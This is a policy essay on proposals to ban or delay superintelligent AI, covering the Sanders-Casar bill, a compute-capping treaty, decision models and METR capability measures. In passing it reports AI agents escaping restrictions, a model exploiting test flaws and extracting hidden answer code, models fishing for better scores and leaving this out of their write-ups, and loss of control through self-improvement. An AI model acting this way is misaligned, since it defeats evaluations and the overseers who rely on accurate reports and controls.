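The sponsors cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions as evidence that companies are losing control of their systems. They also want to hold AI companies to their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and says none had taken meaningful steps to honor them. The criticism was a little harsh on Anthropic, given its safeguards against biological weapons, but Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is a good argument for putting such a commitment in a statute.

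Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI laws. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

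The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again. Stanton says Democrats will control both chambers from then on, which would help, but supporting some AI legislation doesn't mean supporting this bill, and President Trump could veto it. The bill may mostly affect the debate. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the effort failed, it showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

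### What a ban has to define

A ban may not need safety rules, but its supporters cannot put off defining in detail what it bans. Someone who might go to prison for building a superintelligence should be able to tell beforehand whether the next model will count as one. The bill's test of beating people "in most domains" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court would have to settle its meaning later. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call reports would include the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, that could cover models already on sale.

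Scher and colleagues also define superintelligence, but they try not to depend on the definition. Their agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone who exceeded these limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore have to prove how much computation someone used, but not what the model might be able to do.

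This answers the objection, but it would also ban the training of many models that nobody thinks are dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow, by its drafters' estimate. People could keep using such models but could not train them much further. The treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Its drafters call their figures best guesses that negotiators should revise, and they defend setting the limits low because a limit that is too high could be fatal.

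A limit on computation also gets weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations, the bottom of the monitored range, would produce what takes 10^24 today (3^4.2 is about 100). So they would also prohibit research into better training methods for general AI. They find this regrettable and try to keep the prohibition narrow, but without it their thresholds would soon do very little to limit capabilities. Aguirre, who also wants hard caps on computation, concedes that computation might one day become largely irrelevant to a system's capability.

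So Ball's worry about writing a law around one technical design also applies to the draft agreement. People can write a ban without deciding what would make a superintelligence safe, but they have to assume something about how someone would build one.

### Whether rivals would comply

In Washington, the most common objection to a ban is that China would keep developing superintelligence. Roll Call reported that the day before the bill came out, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it does not address what Chinese companies would do. Sanders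 did address this, telling Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now".

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the pause would take effect without them. Congress would have to fund a new cabinet department, and officials would have to staff it fully and write its rules, which would almost certainly take longer than six months. On these figures, the pause makes most sense as a first step towards a treaty and is hard to defend as a policy for America alone.

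The draft agreement relies on frontier AI needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and allow clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) only in monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, and whistleblowers could get asylum. If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the work, a phrase that seems to allow sabotage or force.

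Parts of this have precedents. Governments banned blinding laser weapons by treaty, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft's main model, is less reassuring. The drafters credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The drafters think even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many, and they hope tougher enforcement would prevent any exceptions.

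Aguirre's answer to the race is that neither country would gain by winning it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China and the American government would lose control of the United States. Each country would then have a selfish reason to stop, and verification would only have to reassure it that the other had stopped too. This is probably the best reply available, but it works only on leaders who believe that control is impossible, and Trump's remark suggests that he does not. Aguirre thinks that changing enough minds will take either an intense campaign or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". Relying on a disaster would be awkward for a policy meant to avoid learning from one, although a disaster that people survived would be enough.

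### How a ban would end

Critics also worry that a temporary measure will never end. Sanders gave them some grounds in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. The bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates" it. The pause in the superintelligence bill could end without a second vote, but only if the department were working. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one that disliked the pause could fill them quickly and issue minimal rules.

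Scher and colleagues accept that their halt might last decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want a treaty that allows for a long halt even if leaders later settle for a short one. They suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a record of several years' success and agree on which methods work, once there are strong controls on misuse, and once there is a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Governments have never solved either problem, so a ban that waited for both could easily become permanent.

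The treaty's Executive Council would start with the United States and China as members and act only by consensus, so either country alone could keep the ban in place, but either could also block tighter limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If training methods improved despite the research ban, one veto would be enough to leave the limits too high.

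It is also unclear how scientists could reach the consensus that would end the ban. They would have to judge a superintelligence safe based only on work with weaker systems, yet supporters want a ban now partly because they doubt that lessons from weaker systems will carry over. Amodei similarly doubts that a pause in 2023 would have taught anyone much. Aguirre hopes for provable safety, which could solve this problem because a proof would not depend on trial and error, but nobody has such a proof for anything like a modern AI system.

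Some researchers hope to use AI systems to do the alignment work, which might make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues doubt this, arguing that the early systems may not be good enough and better ones may not be trustworthy enough. The agreement they propose would stop development before AI could automate AI research. OpenAI's account of automating its own research suggests that point is already close. They wrote in November 2025 that the agreement would probably work if governments adopted it then, but that delay could weaken it.

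### Who would hold the power

A ban strong enough to work would give governments a lot of new power. Under the draft agreement, officials could inspect training code and data, interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that look risky. The proposal presents this as feasible because only around 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. Two governments, one of them a one-party state, would make most of the decisions. Countries that stayed out could not own or operate the restricted chips.

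Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but say the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company built a superintelligence that did obey orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict some nuclear research and conduct extensive surveillance.

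The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it is not a useful way to think about AI, governments would gain the powers without preventing anything. Someone unsure whether they are right would want the least intrusive ban that still worked. Aguirre's version comes closer to this by building limits into the chips, which would need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep running. Several bodies could share control of the licences, so that no single government could switch a model on or off, and overseers would see how much computation people used without seeing their data. But these limits would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with less computation, which is why Scher and colleagues think governments have to watch the researchers too.

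## When waiting is worth its cost

Whether to write a rule now or wait for a better one depends on how much harm the early rule would prevent and whether the later one would arrive in time. A small decision model shows how much each factor matters. All its figures are invented and it compares only average losses, so it can help people find where they disagree but is not enough to decide on a policy.

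### An illustrative model

Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligent AI poses a severe risk, which will do harm H if nobody prevents it. Lawmakers have two options:

- They can write a rule now. It costs 10 whether or not the risk is real. Because they know little, they aim it badly, and 40% of the harm remains.
- They can wait, and write a rule only if the risk turns out to be real. This rule costs 5 and leaves 5% of the harm, but it arrives in time only with probability q. Otherwise all the harm occurs.

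With H = 100, the early rule loses 18 on average: its cost of 10, plus a 20% chance of the 40 in harm it doesn't prevent. Doing nothing loses 20 on average. A later rule that arrives in time prevents 95 of the harm at a cost of 5, which saves 90 if the harm would have occurred, or 18 on average. If q is the chance that the later rule arrives in time, waiting loses 20 − 18q on average. This is less than 18 when q is above 0.11, so lawmakers should wait even if they will probably be late, as long as q is above that threshold.

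The other rows in the table change one assumption at a time, starting from H = 1,000.

| | Early rule loses | Waiting loses | Waiting wins if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 100 | 18 | 20 − 18q | 0.11 |
| H = 1,000 | 90 | 200 − 189q | 0.58 |
| H = 1,000, 40% chance of severe risk | 170 | 400 − 378q | 0.61 |
| H = 1,000, 2% chance of severe risk | 18 | 20 − 18.9q | 0.11 |
| H = 1,000, early rule leaves 80% of the harm | 170 | 200 − 189q | 0.16 |

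Once the expected harm is large, making it larger hardly affects the choice. The costs of the rules then matter very little, and lawmakers are comparing a guaranteed 60% reduction in harm with a 95% reduction that they get only with probability q. The required q therefore never rises above about 0.63. People who think the risk is negligible, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it may be, have a good reason to wait. But someone who puts the probability of the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 40% can still give the same advice.

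They are more likely to disagree about how good the early rule would be. If it leaves 80% of the harm in place, waiting needs to succeed only about one time in six to be the better choice. Amodei thought a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important dangers, which in effect means it would have left much of the harm in place.

The case for a ban depends more on the size of the harm. Suppose a ban causes a loss of 100 and leaves only 5% of the harm. With H = 1,000, the total loss under the ban is 110, which is worse than under the badly aimed rule. With H = 10,000, the total loss is 200 under the ban and 810 under the badly aimed rule, and waiting beats the ban only if q is above 0.95.

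### What preparation adds

If H is 1,000 and q is 0.5, waiting loses 105.5, and the early rule is better because it loses only 90. Suppose the government spends 1 on preparation, by hiring people who can test models and drafting legal powers in advance, and this raises q to 0.8. Waiting then loses 49.8, including the 1 spent on preparation, and is better than both alternatives. But if preparation raises q only to 0.55, waiting loses about 97 and the early rule is again better.

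Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to govern transformative AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. The model's figures support preparing. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 would cover its cost even if the chance of a severe risk were only 0.4%. If preparation raised q only to 0.55, it would still save more than eight times what it costs. But a government that has prepared sensibly can still be wrong to wait. It also needs to know whether q is now high enough, which depends on how much warning it will get and how fast it can act.

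If-then commitments can raise q too, since lawmakers who have already agreed on a response have less to argue about when the warning comes.

### If lawmakers can revise the early rule

The model's most serious omission is lawmakers' option to write the early rule and replace it later. Suppose the better rule still arrives in time with probability q and still costs 5. With H = 1,000, writing early and revising loses 90 − 69q. Waiting is then better only if q is above 0.92, compared with 0.58 when revision isn't an option. If the government also pays for preparation and raises q to 0.8, the loss falls to about 36, well below the 49.8 for preparing and waiting.

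An early rule could also make a better replacement less likely. Companies that have paid to comply with the early rule may defend it, and legislators may feel they have dealt with the subject. If the early rule cut the chance of a timely replacement from 0.8 to below 0.6, it would be better to prepare and wait. So it matters a great deal whether early laws are hard to repeal, and the American record on that is mixed.

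The model also leaves out the possibility that an early reporting duty might itself produce the information lawmakers need for a better rule. It assumes that lawmakers learn for certain, at no cost, whether the risk is real, which makes waiting look better than it is. It includes the lost benefits of AI in the cost of 10, which could be far too low for a rule that stopped a useful technology. It also treats a loss of 1,000 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100, which many people would reject if the larger loss meant human extinction.

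### Option value and the irreversibility effect

Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth intact. Because development is irreversible, a government that expects to learn more has an extra reason to wait. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and economists call it the irreversibility effect. Environmental economists often call this added value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

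For example, suppose a dam would be worth 10 to the council deciding whether to build it, but would flood a valley. The valley has an even chance of being worth 16 or nothing, and in a year biologists will know which. Building now gains 2 on average (10 − 8), so the council would build if it had to choose between now and never. If it waits, losing a year of electricity reduces the dam's value to 9, but the council will build only if the valley turns out to be worthless, which gains 4.5 on average (half of 9). Even a council that doesn't mind risk can prefer to wait if it expects to learn something it can act on.

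In this example, waiting means leaving the valley alone, but in debates about AI it usually means that lawmakers hold off while companies keep building. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore doesn't automatically support regulators who want to wait. If building a superintelligence is the step that nobody can undo, the argument supports making the companies wait.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

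Rules can be hard to undo as well. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy that work in opposite directions. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke proves harmless, which is a reason to wait, but pollution that stays in the air for a century is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares acting now with never acting, ignores both.

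*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) derives theoretical results on two opposing effects of expecting to learn more. A society may want to pollute less today, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment proves wasted. Theory alone cannot settle which effect matters more. Some economists who simulated climate policy found that the sunk investment mattered more, while a model that allowed for avoidable catastrophes gave more weight to the lasting pollution.

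Pindyck calculates how much waiting a policy's cost can justify. In the basic version of the model, a government can pay an unrecoverable sum to end emissions of a pollutant. It knows how much harm each unit of pollution does today, but that harm changes unpredictably over time. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would act once the harm per unit is high enough that the expected harm avoided equals the cost. Pindyck shows that it should wait until the harm per unit is γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. The multiplier is 1.5 if γ is 3, and 2 if γ is 2.

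This is a respectable argument for waiting under uncertainty, but it assumes the government can watch the harm build up. In Pindyck's model, a government that waits too long suffers some extra pollution but can still stop it.

The irreversible harm from losing control of a superintelligence probably outweighs the irreversible harm from a modest rule. The comparison is less clear for a ban that gives two governments permanent powers of inspection, because those powers could be hard to take back.

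### Whether coming knowledge is a reason to act sooner

The prospect of better science has a second effect, which would exist even if every decision were reversible. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compare two societies that face the same risk from a substance that may be toxic. One expects scientists to learn how toxic it is and the other does not. If the first society adjusts its precautions once it knows more, its future exposure will depend on what scientists find, so its future is more uncertain from today's standpoint. That uncertainty is a reason to make some sacrifices early, even though being able to adjust later might seem an obvious reason to do less now.

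Gollier and colleagues show that expecting to learn more about a risk justifies greater early sacrifices only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier, is more than twice the aversion to risk. In a standard family of preferences, this holds only for a society willing to bet its consumption on a coin toss that would either double it or halve it. Most people would probably refuse that bet, so on this account the expectation of learning more is often a reason to take somewhat fewer precautions now. Society may still need to take some, because the result only compares the precautions of two societies that both face the risk, one of which expects to learn more.

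*Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) concludes that the common advice to keep more flexibility when the future is more uncertain is consistent with the irreversibility effect but has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh the irreversibility effect. So anyone who argues for early rules on AI by citing uncertainty also has to argue that the harm is irreversible and large compared with the cost of the rules.

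### How fast to adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows beforehand whether the new technology will bring a disaster, such as mass disinformation or crippling cyberattacks. If it does, a more capable technology will do more damage, and some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old one.

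In the model, the government learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen. In a numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it is meant to include lesser misuses too. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes twenty years on average. Twenty years without one would therefore lower the probability from 20% to about 8%.

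A sector should switch to the new technology once the yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, times the damage and lost output that would follow. Sectors where AI could do little damage switch first. In one example, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what they produce. Under the best policy, full adoption would then take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year and the old one's by 2%.

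If the technology's productivity grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because it increases the damage a disaster would do. It also reduces what society loses by waiting, since more of the benefits lie far in the future and society will still get most of them if it starts late. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

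In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough time had passed without a disaster would be cruder, but still better than leaving companies alone. Both policies require officials to know roughly which uses are most dangerous, and supporters of waiting say they lack some of that knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to assume some of it.

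Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and warn that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the figures it depends on. Their model also fits superintelligence less well than ordinary AI. It concerns the use of a technology that already exists, so it doesn't cover a laboratory accident before anyone adopts the product. It also works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example, and many people who expect superintelligence expect much faster growth.

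### Learning by using it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that people can learn about harms just by waiting. Gans thinks some harms from AI appear only when people use it. A social media algorithm, for instance, may look harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once millions use it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had already pointed out the same assumption in Fisher's earlier work with Arrow on wilderness development, where information arrived whether or not anybody developed the land.

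A government may have to allow AI in order to learn about it. Suppose a year's use of a technology brings benefits of 1, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 a year. The expected loss in the first year is 0.2 (1.2 − 1). By the end of that year, the government knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the government withdraws it. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case people gain another 1 in the second year. The expected gain over the two years is 0.5 (0.7 − 0.2), so the first year's expected loss is worth accepting.

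Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory and finds that the effect on early adoption also depends on whether society can reverse the adoption. "Optimistic" here means expecting the benefits to exceed the harms.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| People learn in the laboratory | No effect | Slower if optimistic, no effect if pessimistic |

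Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. The argument for going faster is convincing for harms like these, which governments can reverse, but much weaker for a superintelligence that people could no longer switch off. Gans also accepts that a government has a reason for caution when adoption is irreversible.

Learning from laboratory tests is also difficult, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If neither use nor testing is a good way to learn about superintelligence, governments will learn slowly. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes that in climate policy, waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of rapid tipping favour early action. Superintelligence looks more like the second case, at least if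 the people who expect it soon are right.

### Limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can scale up a technology but never scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care less about the harm or gain more from success. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

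They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may have scaled up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. The company can always go slower, and would usually do so because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. In the model, that caution benefits the public too. Among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

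An adaptive limit is an early rule that regulators expect to revise, so it largely avoids the choice between the early and late rules in the illustrative model. The speed limits that Amodei wants and the rising limits that OpenAI has proposed have roughly this form. But the guarantee is only that the result will be at least as good as the regulator could get by steering the technology itself, and that result may be poor if the regulator understands very little. The guarantee also depends on officials being able to measure how far a company has scaled up and enforce the cap.

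Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks what a regulator can safely set before anyone knows how well safety research works. (Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Gans who studied adoption.) The paper's model follows an AI company for about 18 months, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI models more capable and making them safer. Slowing down gives safety research more time but also means living longer with each dangerous AI model.

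In Gan's baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Gan presents these figures as the results of a scenario built on judgments about risk, not as estimates. In the cases Gan tested, fixing constant shares of computing power in advance did only slightly worse than choosing them after learning how safety research works. Some detailed rules may therefore be safe to write early, even without that knowledge.

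A promise of this kind still leaves something uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which also studies how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, notes that each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A ceiling on risk, for instance, may delay the finishing date, while a deadline may lead to more risk than anyone wanted.

An important exception to Gan's result is that early commitment has a greater downside when safety research also makes models more capable, because the regulator then doesn't know how the rule will affect the pace of AI. Gan also points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. A law that required companies to spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety would have to define safety research, and a company could meet the requirement with work that brought superintelligence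 closer.

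## How much warning lawmakers will have

In the decision model, waiting for a better rule is worthwhile only if that rule is likely to arrive in time. That depends on how long lawmakers take to turn a proposal into a binding duty and how much AI advances in the meantime.

### Laws and models on one calendar

METR's "time horizon" rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

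p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against confusing it with how long a model can work unattended.

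A model can sometimes do tasks well beyond its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Extrapolating a curve through those two points gives it roughly a one-in-three chance of completing a 40-hour task. That success rate would be poor for an employee, but it could be enough for an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

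The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines models' scores on more than 40 benchmarks, by Clark's count, into a single scale. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score later in the month.

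The table compares these measures with three legal cases. Its last two columns show how much AI would advance during an equally long process today if task lengths kept doubling every 129 days (METR's fitted rate since 2023) and the index kept rising by 14 points a year.

| | Proposed | Duty in force | Time taken | Doublings of task length | Rise in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | about 3 | 14 points |
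| SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | about 5 | 27 points |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | about 12 | 60 points |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | June 1988 | 78 months | about 18 | 91 points |

The second row is a fairer measure of California's speed than the first, because legislators had already spent most of 2024 arguing about SB 1047. SB 53 also requires much less than a licence or a ban would. In Europe, the duties on general-purpose models started in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. The treaty, which Sanders had in mind when he invoked Reagan and Gorbachev, took six and a half years from Reagan's first offer. Soviet negotiators stayed away from the talks for more than a year of that time.

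Eighteen doublings should not be read as a forecast, but the shorter rows are more credible because comparable growth has already happened. In March 2024, a month after SB 1047 appeared, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people about four minutes. GPT-5.2, the newest model on Metavert's list when SB 53 took effect, could do tasks that take about six hours, nearly ninety times as long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time was 3.6 months.

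### How far to trust the measures

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

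Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) put the model's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A law that took effect at, say, a 100-hour horizon would have left officials arguing about whether this model had reached it.

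Equal multiples don't mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So part of the increase from four minutes to six hours was relatively easy, and later doublings may represent more progress than the early ones did.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon be able to replace a research team. It is less reassuring about hacking, because software often shows at once whether an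 attack has worked, much as it does in METR's tests.

### When AI speeds up its own development

All the figures in the table assume a steady pace. Recursive self-improvement would quicken that pace, because each generation of AI would help to build the next one sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* that this acceleration could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

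There is some evidence that the speed-up has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio was 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

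A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). (Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. Growth in computing power has not sped up enough to explain the change, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, making labour alone four times as fast only doubles the rate of discovery, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times, because the easy ideas are found first.

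Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends largely on how many times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort, a number that Eth and Davidson (2025) try to estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If the number is above one, progress can keep accelerating on its own, but if it is below one, progress slows unless something else, such as computing power, keeps growing.

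Even a modest acceleration in AI development would give lawmakers less warning. If development ran at twice its old pace next year and four times its old pace the year after, a law that took those two years to pass would arrive after what used to be six years' worth of progress.

Lawmakers may also get the warning late. Measured gains in capability are "intrinsically a lagging metric", as METR (2026) put it in July, because they can be observed only once a model has them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The review was published on November 5, almost one doubling later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic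 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping rival developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration, so legislators could not check that evidence in the published version.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes three ways this could go.

In the first case, progress stalls. AI might need a new idea, rather than more computing power, to develop good research judgment, or chips and electricity might run short. Society would still have to adapt to today's models, but governments would have more time than in the other two cases. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the trends it measures has slowed yet.

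In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks development is heading this way. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits the gains. If AI does 90% of a job instantly, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the whole job gets at most ten times faster. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

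The third is full recursive self-improvement, whose pace depends on computing power and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. Small flaws in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control, or the models might be well enough aligned to solve the problem themselves. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part, but it expects much of the outside world to stay slow. More intelligence cannot make elections happen "sooner than a constitution dictates", and the agreements that let countries verify each other's disarmament took decades to build.

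Which scenario comes true depends mostly on whether models acquire good research judgment, and Anthropic's evidence is mixed. The company asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a wrong direction. A second model, given the outcome of the work, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model in April 2026 above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

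### Whether models can invent

In a more direct test of invention, Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to devise a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

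Fable's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the method slowed training. It also seems to have been adapted from earlier work. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable's working described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the practice only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Two newer models still could not fully match the human technique, even though their training data probably included the paper describing it.

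This is one task, and newer models have since overtaken both main contestants. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. But METR found a similar weakness in November when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These results don't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. AI can greatly speed up a company of human researchers while still being a poor researcher on its own, as in Anthropic's second scenario. Lawmakers have time until AI's judgment catches up with that of human researchers, and nobody has a good way to predict when that will happen.

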